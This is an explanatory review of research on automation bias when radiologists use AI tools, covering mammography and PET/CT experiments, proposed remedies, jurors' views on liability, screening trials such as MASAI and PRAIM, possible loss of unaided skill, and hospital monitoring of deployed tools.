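Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale whose categories help doctors decide what to do next. A simulated AI system suggested a category for each one. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The group sizes in the table come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

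| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings, suggestion right | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, though still in fewer than half of cases. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which would mean unnecessary tests for healthy women.

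The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it does not show how the radiologists would have done alone. The gap of 60 points for the inexperienced group combines the help they got from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. Suppose they would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly unaided. Right suggestions then added about 20 points and wrong ones cost about 40. If e is the share of suggestions that are wrong, g the gain when they are right and h the loss when they are wrong, the overall change in accuracy is

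(1 − e) × g − e × h

Accuracy would rise by 2 points if 30% of suggestions were wrong, as in the experiment, and by 17 points if 5% were wrong. The AI can therefore improve accuracy overall even if radiologists do much worse when its suggestions are wrong, although this calculation treats a missed cancer as no worse than a false alarm.

An error rate of 30% is far higher than a hospital would accept, and it is unclear which way this biases the result. Frequent errors may have made the radiologists suspicious, in which case a tool that is nearly always right would mislead them more often when it fails. But the ten correct suggestions at the start may have led them to trust the system more than it deserved.

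### Cancers the tool left unmarked

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used real errors made by a commercial mammography tool from Lunit. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with the tool's marks, which appeared on any area scoring 10 or more out of 100. The researchers deliberately included many mammograms that the tool had got wrong. It had missed the cancer on 14 and raised a false alarm on another 14. It was right about the other 32, of which 26 showed cancer.

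Of the 14 cancers the tool missed, a typical reader found ten unaided (median sensitivity 71%) and five or six with AI (39%). If a tool misses 10 of every 100 cancers, a fall of this size means radiologists would miss about three that they would have found unaided. To make up for this, the tool would have to help them find at least three extra cancers among the other 90.

With AI, the readers' median specificity rose from 21% to 39% on the 14 healthy mammograms that the tool had wrongly marked, so they raised fewer false alarms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these mammograms, which the tool marked in three places, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had marked a suspicious area on it unaided, but only two did so with AI. The readers may have taken 35 out of 100 as reassuring, although Lunit's developer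 recommends recall at scores of 10 or more.

Both results would follow if the readers had become more reluctant to recall anyone. Two-thirds of the women in the test had cancer, and in the first round the readers recalled most of the healthy women whom the tool had wrongly flagged. They might have recalled fewer women on a second viewing even without AI. A control group that read the mammograms twice unaided would have shown whether this was the case.

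Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, found the same pattern in a larger set of 758 women, half of them with cancer. Three Swedish radiologists shared the double reading and met to agree on recalls, first without AI and six weeks later with Lunit's software. Sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% and specificity rose from 67% to 86%. With AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had earlier missed.

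In the individual readings, the radiologists changed their rating from "suspicious" to "not suspicious" 168 times and in the other direction six times. Most of the changes involved mammograms they had rated as intermediate, and about two-thirds of those changes were correct. They were more likely to dismiss a cancer if its signs were subtle, such as a slight tissue distortion, than if it appeared as a cluster of tiny calcium deposits.

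Al-Bazzaz and colleagues argue that automation bias covers two effects: following wrong suggestions of any kind, and a general shift towards the tool's own balance between missed cancers and false alarms, which in this study was set for ordinary screening. A screening programme might want the second effect, because it could make strict and lenient radiologists more alike. It would then need to consider how radiologists react to the tool, as well as the tool's accuracy, when choosing the threshold.

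#### What the eye tracking showed

Taib and colleagues also recorded fixations, the moments when a reader's gaze rests on one spot. On the cancers the tool missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without. In a 25-second reading, that is about 11 fixations instead of 12. That difference seems too small to explain a 32-point fall in sensitivity. But the rate covers the whole mammogram, so attention to the cancer itself could have dropped more. Some readers may also have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it.

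Pesapane writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, an article for trainees, that the eye tracking explained the mechanism, but the figures don't support so strong a claim. Individual fixations were also slightly shorter with AI, at 0.54 seconds against 0.56. The researchers' abstract reports this for the tool's false alarms, while AuntMinnie reports it for the missed cancers.

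An earlier eye-tracking study by Gommers and colleagues was more favourable. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) reports that AI improved radiologists' accuracy and drew more of their attention to suspicious areas. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that the researchers saw a possible risk of automation bias in this. The two studies are compatible, because drawing attention to the AI's marks helps when the cancer is under a mark and harms when it is elsewhere.

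### Wrong advice before and after the radiologist's opinion

Filippo Pesapane's team at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan tested whether the timing of wrong AI advice matters and whether heatmaps reduce its effect. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes the study, published in *European Radiology* in 2026. Six radiologists read 200 mammography examinations three times, at least a month apart: first unaided, then with an AI recommendation, and finally with the recommendation and a heatmap. The researchers moved 30% of the AI's recommendations up or down by one category without telling the radiologists. The radiologists saw some of the altered recommendations before forming an opinion and the others afterwards.

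| Timing of the wrong recommendation | Bias measured | AI only | AI with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the radiologist's opinion | Followed the wrong recommendation | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| After the radiologist's opinion | Changed a correct opinion towards the wrong recommendation | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The two least experienced radiologists followed wrong advice most often (41.7% when the advice came first), and the two most experienced followed it least often (30.0%). With two people in each group, this is weak evidence about the effect of experience, but it agrees with the results of Dratsch and colleagues.

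Heatmaps roughly halved both kinds of error, the largest effect of any remedy described here, but there is reason to expect less in practice. The heatmap phase always came last, so the radiologists were seeing the images for the third time. The effect was also smaller in the researchers' adjusted analysis than in the raw counts. For advice shown first, the adjusted odds ratio of 0.56 would lower an error rate of 36% to about 24%, whereas halving it would give 18%.

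The third reason is that the errors were artificial. If the heatmaps showed the network's original calculation, they would not have matched the altered recommendations, and a radiologist who saw a high category beside a heatmap with nothing convincing on it would have had a clue that something was wrong. When a network makes its own mistake, the heatmap comes from the same mistaken calculation and may support the wrong answer.

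Half of the examinations showed cancer. The researchers present the results as a demonstration that this bias exists and can be changed, not as an estimate of how often it occurs in screening.

### Planted errors that did little harm

*Comparative effectiveness of standard vs. AI-assisted PET/CT reading workflow* (Frood, Willaime and colleagues, 2024) found much less automation bias. Nine radiologists at three UK centres reported 15 scans of patients with lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The scans combined CT with PET, on which most active lymphoma appears bright. Six weeks later, the radiologists reported the same scans using software that displayed outlines of the diseased areas. They believed that AI had drawn the outlines, but a radiologist had prepared them. The outlines were correct on five scans, included healthy areas such as the tonsils on another five, and left out some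 of the disease on the last five.

In 80 of the 88 reports on scans that the AI had outlined wrongly, the errors did no harm. In five of the other eight, the reader misinterpreted a healthy area that the AI had included, and in the remaining three, all by trainees, the reader overlooked disease that the AI had left out. Independent assessors found no significant difference in quality between AI-assisted and unaided reports, and the median reporting time fell from 15.0 to 13.3 minutes with AI.

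The radiologists did less well when a questionnaire asked whether the outlines were wrong. They failed to identify the error in 19 of 88 cases, and trainees accounted for 13 of those. Some may have corrected the error in their report without mentioning it, or grown tired of questionnaires. Six of the nine radiologists felt the outlines had biased them. Several of the researchers worked for the companies that supplied the software and the reporting platform.

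Several differences could explain why wrong outlines did little harm here, while the failure to mark breast cancers did a lot. A radiologist spends about 15 minutes on a PET/CT scan and less than a minute on a screening mammogram. Lymphoma that the outlines leave out may still be bright on the scan, whereas a cancer that a mammography tool misses is often faint. Every patient in the PET/CT study had lymphoma, so the radiologists had a reason to keep searching. Two-thirds of the outlines were wrong, so the radiologists also had many chances to learn not to rely on them.

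The studies also defined errors differently. Dratsch and colleagues counted a rating as wrong if it was even one category off, whether or not the patient's care would have changed. In the PET/CT study, an error counted only if it affected the content of the report. This difference in scoring may explain part of the contrast.

If expecting disease helps radiologists catch cancers that the AI fails to mark, the experiments on mammograms may underestimate the risk of missing them in real screening. Wolfe, a Harvard professor of ophthalmology and radiology quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), points out that people miss more targets as the targets become rarer. In every experimental set whose composition is known, at least half of the women had cancer. In screening, fewer than one in 100 do, and a mammogram without marks confirms what the radiologist already expects.

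### Remedies

#### Forming an opinion first

Many experts recommend that radiologists read the image before they see the AI's output. Pesapane's experiment tested this directly, and reading first gave almost no protection. The radiologists gave in to wrong advice in 33.9% of cases when they had formed an opinion first and in 36.1% when they had not. The first figure may be too low, because it counts only correct opinions that a radiologist abandoned, and some of the 180 first opinions were presumably wrong already.

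A reasonably good AI tool can still do more good than harm when radiologists see its advice after making their own assessment. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust* (Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2024), 20 Dutch radiologists assessed lung nodules on seven CT scans, first alone and then with AI. They changed their follow-up recommendation in 12 of 140 assessments. Seven of those changes corrected a wrong recommendation, and one did the reverse.

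A recorded first opinion also lets a department see when the AI changed a radiologist's mind and whether the change was right. Pesapane suggests that radiologists write one line whenever they overrule the tool or accept its result over their own. After a year, these notes would show where the tool fails locally.

#### Hiding or showing scores

Agarwal and colleagues predicted that radiologists would do better without the AI's output on cases where the AI was uncertain. They based this on how radiologists behaved in their chest X-ray experiment, and did not test the policy. In RSNA's press release, Dratsch instead suggests showing the probability of each output so that users know how confident the system is. But the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment saw probabilities, which did not make them more accurate on average, so showing them is unlikely to be enough.

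Al-Bazzaz and colleagues mention a compromise that other researchers have tried, in which the AI intervenes only when the radiologist seems about to make an obvious mistake. This removes the marks that draw attention away from the rest of the image. It would also keep the radiologist from assuming that an unmarked image is normal, as long as they don't start to assume the same when the AI doesn't intervene.

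Another option is to change what the tool marks. Taib and colleagues recommend that vendors set thresholds to minimise missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false alarms. In their study, though, readers took a median of 34 seconds over mammograms with four or more marks and 25 seconds over those with none. The advice also depends on radiologists being good at rejecting false alarms, and the inexperienced radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues were not good at this. Nobody in the eye-tracking study read the same images at a lower threshold, so the benefit is an assumption.

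#### Explanations

The results for explanations are mixed. Besides the heatmap experiment, *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* reports a benefit for four radiologists judging suspicious breast lesions. But persuasive explanations from language models made readers more likely to accept wrong diagnoses. Pesapane warns that a heatmap can also make an error more convincing, and advises radiologists to treat the heatmap as a prompt to look again.

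In the study by Ewals and colleagues, half of the radiologists saw each nodule's features, such as its size and margin, beside the AI's estimate of whether it was cancer. Their trust in the system fell, and some of them had noticed that nodules with similar features received different estimates. The other radiologists' trust did not change significantly. Lower trust may have been the right response to an inconsistent tool, but seeing the features did not significantly change how often radiologists revised their assessments.

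#### Onboarding and training on known errors

Before they started, all 20 radiologists in that study took a tutorial on the system's abilities and weaknesses, with examples of missed nodules and false alarms. Their average score on a test of what the system could do rose from 5.7 to 8.6 out of 11. One version of the tutorial also asked questions and gave feedback on the answers, but it worked no better than the version that only presented information.

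The study shows that a short tutorial teaches radiologists where a tool fails. It could not show whether the tutorial protects them from those failures, because it had no group without a tutorial. Pesapane's team proposes going further, with structured training on common AI errors and teaching sessions on cases where radiologists and AI disagreed, but they did not test this. Radiologists who have learned about a weakness may still forget it after reading many scans.

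#### Checklists

A checklist can remind people to search the whole image and to consider what the AI can't assess. McLaughlin, McFadden and colleagues (2024) gave one to 14 radiographers who interpret bone X-rays (*An evaluation of a checklist in musculoskeletal radiographic image interpretation*). Each read five examinations with AI, then again with AI and the checklist. Eleven scored the same both times, and three scored lower with the checklist.

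This study is a poor test of protection against AI errors because it included only examinations on which the AI was right. Following the AI every time would have earned a perfect score, so a checklist that made radiographers question the AI could only lower their scores. Each score was also based on only five examinations, so one changed answer moved it by 20 percentage points.

### Legal blame for disagreeing with the AI

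Dratsch also suggests that radiologists may resist automation bias better if they feel accountable for their own decisions. Accountability could have the opposite effect if courts punish a radiologist more harshly for overruling an AI that turns out to be right.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how potential jurors would judge radiologists sued over missed findings. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the experiment, in which more than 1,300 members of the public read about such lawsuits, including one against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed.

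| What participants read about the AI | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI involved | just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned its false omission rate | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time, but participants were much more likely to find fault with the radiologist if the AI had been right. They were more lenient when told the AI's error rates, which gives hospitals another reason to measure those rates locally.

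In a second experiment, published in March 2026, the AI correctly flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist wrongly dismissed it. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in their duty when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it. The share fell to 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. That is close to the 56% in the earlier experiment for a radiologist who had no AI, though the participants were different people.

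Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that these attitudes give radiologists an incentive not to disagree with AI. A single wrong dismissal may become evidence against a radiologist in court, where they get no credit for correctly dismissing 100 false alarms. If radiologists protect themselves by ordering more tests, patients bear the discomfort and anxiety, and everyone shares the cost.

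The incentive is plausible, but these experiments measured the opinions of mock jurors, not the behaviour of radiologists. Most malpractice claims also settle out of court. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) cites US evidence that lay jurors are more likely to blame doctors who reject AI recommendations. It also notes that in some other countries liability is determined by court-appointed experts, who may know more than jurors about how often AI is wrong.

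Bernstein said in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that reading each scan twice takes longer but probably lowers the legal risk, and that each practice has to weigh the two. In the Milan experiment, forming an opinion first did little to stop radiologists from following wrong advice. A hospital that adopted the second reading mainly for legal reasons could therefore protect its radiologists in court more than its patients.

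## Results from screening trials and routine practice

Studies of patients whose care depends on the reading are needed to show whether AI leaves patients better or worse off overall, because experiments with planted errors cannot show this. The strongest of these patient studies are in breast screening.

### MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden to AI-supported screening or to ordinary double reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, Transpara version 1.7.0 gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first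 Lancet study shows*.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) added data on interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a normal screen.

| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
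|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI, radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. They recalled 8% more women, a difference that could be due to chance, and the number of false alarms barely changed.

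The 44% reduction in readings probably meant a similar reduction in reading time, even though the examinations read by only one radiologist were mostly the easier ones. In the German study described below, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations the software classified as normal and 67 seconds on the rest. If the tenth of MASAI examinations that needed two readers took 67 seconds per reading and the others took 39, total reading time would have fallen by about 42%.

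#### Why interval cancers matter most

Finding more cancers does not prove that screening has improved, because some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and finding them (overdiagnosis) leads to unnecessary treatment. Removing the second reader from most examinations could also cause dangerous cancers to be missed. Many of these would cause symptoms before the next screening round and be counted as interval cancers, which are typically more aggressive than other breast cancers. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says in The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* that researchers use the interval cancer rate as a substitute for deaths from breast cancer, which take much longer to measure.

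MASAI was a non-inferiority trial. Its aim was to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse than double reading, and the researchers decided in advance that "much worse" meant 20% more interval cancers. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group. The 95% confidence interval for this ratio is approximately

0.88 × e^(±1.96 × √(1/82 + 1/93))

or 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below 1.20, so the trial met its aim.

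Showing that AI was superior on this measure would have required the whole interval to lie below 1. The result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. AusDoc nevertheless reported that AI "cuts interval cancers by 12%", and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced fewer missed cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, more accurately calls the reduction non-significant. If AI does prevent 12% of interval cancers, a trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of confirming it.

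The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), larger than 2 cm (38 against 48) or of a more aggressive type (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues present these figures as descriptive, and even the largest difference, in aggressive types, could be due to chance.

#### What the extra cancers were

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it came mainly from finding more cancers at screening, with only a small fall in interval cancers. The trial calculated sensitivity as the cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus interval cancers, which gives 338 of 420 with AI and 262 of 355 without. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by 11. If all 76 would have caused symptoms before the next round without AI, interval cancers would have fallen by about 76. Unless chance explains the gap, most of the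 extra cancers would otherwise have been found at a later screen or never.

The characteristics of the 76 additional cancers are fairly reassuring. Of these, 53 were invasive, mainly small tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ cancers, still confined to where they began. About half of the increase in in situ cancers was high-grade, and there was no increase in the lowest grade, which is the least likely to become dangerous. The next screening round could provide better evidence, because if AI finds cancers early, fewer should remain to be found later. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that none of the three published MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

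The trial also does not show which part of the system produced the gain, because the AI both chose the number of readers and marked the images. The benefit may have been larger for women whose cancers are hard to see. In extremely dense breasts, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60% without, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). The researchers used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and most of the radiologists were experienced. Jessie Gommers, the paper's first author, said that the study does not support replacing health professionals with AI.

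### PRAIM, an observational study in Germany

PRAIM was larger than MASAI and closer to ordinary practice, but it was not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. For each examination, the 119 radiologists could use either an AI viewer made by the company Vara or their usual software. An examination counted towards the AI group if at least one of its two readers used the AI viewer. Researchers from Vara co-wrote the paper.

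The viewer's AI tagged the least suspicious examinations, 56.7% of the total, as "normal". It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%, which stayed hidden unless the radiologist judged one of these examinations unsuspicious. The viewer then marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again. The safety net therefore worked as a second reader, but only for examinations that the software rated highly suspicious and the radiologist did not.

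Radiologists saw this prompt on 2,233 of the 260,739 examinations in the AI group and changed their assessment on 1,077. These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. The true number may be slightly lower, because the other radiologist might have noticed some of them, and a reader who expects a prompt may search less carefully the first time. The outcomes of the 1,156 examinations where radiologists rejected the prompt will only become clear with follow-up.

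After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, which is not a significant difference. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ. Detection of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, an increase that could be due to chance. Overdiagnosis is therefore a greater concern here than in MASAI, and the paper has no results for interval cancers.

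#### What the design cannot show

Because radiologists could choose which viewer to use, the two groups ended up with different mixes of examinations, which the researchers had not expected. Some radiologists read the examinations tagged "normal" quickly in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the harder ones, partly because it had better tools for comparing images. As a result, 59.4% of examinations in the AI group had a normal tag, compared with 53.3% in the control group. The harder examinations contain most of the cancers, so a simple comparison would have been biased against the AI group.

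Eisemann and colleagues changed their analysis plan to correct for this. They adjusted for the AI's tag and for which radiologists read the examination, and gave most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group. The results depend heavily on this adjustment. Before it, the recall rate was higher in the AI group (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000), and the gap in detection rates was smaller (6.4 against 6.0 per 1,000).

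Statistical adjustment cannot account for factors nobody recorded, such as a worrying spot that made a radiologist change viewers. As a check, the researchers applied their method to a placebo, where the true effect should be zero. The estimate was 0.8%, which they took to mean that no bias remained. But the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a bias large enough to explain over half of the gain in detection is still possible. Randomisation avoids this problem because radiologists don't choose who gets AI.

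PRAIM also provides some evidence of possible automation bias. Among examinations with a normal tag, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 examinations in the AI group (0.13 per 1,000) and 25 in 107,164 in the control group (0.23 per 1,000). The tag may have led some radiologists to dismiss cancers, but the difference could also be due to chance. Radiologists recalled a slightly larger share of these women in the AI group (1.2% against 1.1%), which is some evidence that they were still looking for cancers.

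AI did not make every reading faster. The median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations tagged normal, 30 seconds for untagged ones and 99 seconds for those that activated the safety net. The study could not measure reading times in the control group, so it does not show how much time AI saved overall.

### Other results from breast screening

In a Spanish study led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot, radiologists did not read the mammograms that AI classed as low risk. They read only about a third of the examinations, according to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Cancer detection rose by 15.2%, from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000, but the recall rate rose by 14.8% and failed the study's test of non-inferiority, according to the abstract on cancer.fr (2026). Because both rose by about the same proportion, a recalled woman was about as likely to have cancer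 as before. Both rates rose in standard digital mammography but stayed stable in tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form.

The Danish results compare screening before and after the introduction of AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 while recalls fell by about 20.5%. This kind of comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time, such as new machines or more experienced staff. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research up to 2025, advises caution about the large gains in such studies.

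De Vries and colleagues report that the 11 extra cancers in the Grampian evaluation were found among 1,345 women whom AI flagged but double reading had not recalled. A further human review of these mammograms led to 55 recalls. Most of the reviews took less than 30 seconds, often because an earlier mammogram showed that the marked area had not changed. Four of the 11 cancers had already gone to arbitration, so the radiologists had noticed something and dismissed it.

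| Programme | Comparison | Cancers found | Women recalled | Radiologists' workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden (MASAI) | randomised | +29% | +8%, not significant | −44% |
| Germany (PRAIM) | radiologists chose | +17.6% | −2.5%, not significant | not measured |
| Spain | AI strategy against standard reading | +15.2% | +14.8% | −63.6% |
| Denmark | before and after | +17% | −20.5% | −33.5% |
| Grampian | same women, with and without the extra AI review | +10.4% | +11.3% | +6% |

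The Grampian researchers also simulated combining the extra review with AI as the second reader whenever it agreed with the first reader that a woman did not need recall. This would still have found all 11 extra cancers and cut workload by up to 31%, with almost no change in recalls. The simulation assumes that radiologists would read the same way if AI replaced a colleague, but the increase in recalls in Spain gives some reason to doubt this.

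Unlike some other analyses, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) found no clear gain from AI. It pooled 13 studies covering 1.03 million screens. The detection rate with AI was 1.01 times the rate with double reading (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.07), and the recall rate was 1.00 times (0.88 to 1.15). One likely reason is that some of the studies were retrospective. In those studies, women flagged only by the AI had no further tests, so their cancers could be missed.

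AI can also help decide who needs a different scan. The ScreenTrustMRI trial offered MRI to women with negative mammograms whom AI had judged to be at high risk. Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that the rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among women who had the MRI than among those who did not. This supports giving extra MRI to women whom the AI selects, but it doesn't show that AI selects them better than another method would, because the comparison was between women with and without MRI.

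*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* names randomised replication in a second health system as a priority. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a UK trial with 700,000 women at 30 sites is testing whether software can replace the second reader.

### Chest X-rays and fractures

Studies outside breast screening can be as large, but the two described here have weaker comparisons. Origo's *Rejtett tüdődaganatokat talált a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) describes a project at 41 hospitals in Hungary, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania. AI analysed 494,688 chest X-rays between January 2025 and August 2026. Radiologists checked the ones it flagged and judged that 4,288 cases needed further tests, which confirmed 209 previously undiagnosed lung cancers. Another 245 suspicious findings were still under investigation.

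About 20 cases went for further tests for each cancer confirmed so far. Nearly half of the patients whose age was known were under 55 or at least 75, outside the target group for lung cancer screening. Reaching such patients is a plausible advantage of checking X-rays that doctors order for other reasons. Where the stage was known, 44% of the cancers had not yet spread to distant organs. But the project had no control group, so nobody knows how many of the 209 cancers radiologists would have found without AI, or whether AI found them earlier.

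The US imaging company SimonMed compared more than 510,000 bone and joint X-rays from before and after it introduced an AI tool that moves suspected fractures up the worklist. For X-rays with a fracture, the average time to a report fell by 83.8%, from about two days to under eight hours. The evidence is weaker because these figures come from the company's own announcement, carried by Business News This Week as *SimonMed to Showcase Advances in AI-Powered Fracture Detection and Automated Radiology Reporting* (2026).

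Reports on X-rays without a fracture also became faster. Triage alone can't explain this, because it only changes the order of the queue. SimonMed must have gained reading capacity between 2022 and 2025, for example through more staff or faster reporting software, and this would have shortened the wait for fractures too. Introducing the tool at different centres in random order would have helped to separate the effect of triage from that of the added capacity.

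### Why trials show gains when experiments show harm

The experiments on automation bias included far more AI errors than radiologists see in practice. Sensitivity fell by 32 percentage points in the study by Taib and colleagues, but the harm from a similar fall in screening would depend on how many cancers the tool misses.

*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports results for a tool that, like the one in MASAI, scores examinations from 1 to 10. Researchers ran it on past mammograms that included 949 cancers found at screening, and it gave 880 of them (92.7%) the top score. Under MASAI's rule, only one radiologist would have read the other 69. In 21 of those 69, only one of the two original radiologists had noticed anything suspicious, so a single reader might have missed about half of the 21, or 1% of all 949. If AI also lowered that reader's sensitivity by 32 percentage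 points on the 69 cancers, the reader would miss another 22, or 2.3% of the 949.

Together, the two losses come to between three and four of every 100 cancers that radiologists find now, while MASAI's gain was 29 per 100. This rough estimate combines different tools and countries, but it shows how AI can cause real harm in some cases and still improve detection overall. A randomised trial measures only the net effect. Some of the 82 women with interval cancers in MASAI's AI group may have had a cancer that a second radiologist would have seen.

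Double reading also misses many cancers that AI could help find. It missed about a quarter of the cancers in MASAI's control group, and *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites a detection rate of about 70% for the German programme. In the Norwegian data, 122 of 305 interval cancers had the top AI score at the last screen. Kelly and colleagues report that Google's system flagged a quarter of interval cancers on older UK mammograms. Radiologists would not find all of these cancers in practice, because many healthy women would have similar scores.

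The trials also had protections that the experiments lacked. In MASAI, two radiologists read every high-scoring examination, so one could question a false alarm that had convinced the other. In PRAIM, radiologists trained on the software first and saw its marks only after forming their own opinion. That order gave little protection against wrong advice in the Milan experiment. But PRAIM's safety net could not lead radiologists to dismiss a cancer they had already noticed, because it appeared only on examinations they had judged unsuspicious.

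MASAI's conditions were also unusually stable, with one named software version and one type of machine. A hospital could get very different results from the same tool if its mammography machines received an upgrade like the one in Grampian. PRAIM is more encouraging on this point because it covered machines from five manufacturers and three updates of the AI models. However, Vara monitored the AI's output throughout, and the published results do not show how detection changed after each update.

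### Loss of unaided skill

Even if AI improves detection while in use, radiologists who rely on it may become worse at reading scans without it. They would still need that skill to read scans when the tool fails, as it did for 29% of eligible women in Grampian, and to notice when the tool is wrong.

The best-known evidence comes from endoscopy, not radiology. In a 2025 study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, researchers measured how often doctors working without AI found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. Sánchez reports that the rate fell from 28.4% before the doctors began using AI routinely to 22.4% afterwards. AI does help doctors find adenomas while it is on, and in a randomised trial of 685 patients it raised the rate from 40.4% to 54.8%.

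The drop is worrying but far from conclusive, because it comes from a single before-and-after comparison and a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of it. Sánchez classes the finding as a signal for further research. It is also unclear how well the finding applies to radiology, since a doctor performing a colonoscopy has to steer the camera as well as recognise what it shows.

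Of the nine main studies Sánchez appraises, only the colonoscopy study measures unaided skill after a period of AI use. The chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues is a little reassuring, because seeing the AI's output in one session did not change radiologists' unaided estimates at least two weeks later. But the experiment involved only a few sessions, which is very different from using AI daily for years.

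AI triage could also affect skill by changing how much radiologists practise. A programme that adopted MASAI's method would need 44% fewer readings, so each radiologist would read far fewer mammograms unless the programme also reduced the number of radiologists. To test whether skill declines, a programme could have radiologists read a set of mammograms with known outcomes before introducing AI and a comparable set a year later, both unaided. Colleagues who had not used AI would need to do the same, to separate the effect of AI from other changes over the year.

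## Monitoring a tool in use

A hospital that installs a tool has to find out whether it performs as well there as it did in trials, and whether it continues to. The Royal College of Radiologists distinguishes between evaluation, audit and monitoring. Evaluation tests the tool before or at installation. Audits periodically compare its output with a reference standard. Monitoring tracks routine figures, such as the share of examinations the tool flags, so that staff notice changes between audits.

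### The monitoring cycle

The cycle starts with an inventory, so that the department knows which tools it has to monitor. UK regulations require one only for software used with ionising radiation, but the College suggests that departments list all their AI devices. It also wants one named person to take responsibility for monitoring and report to the clinical director.

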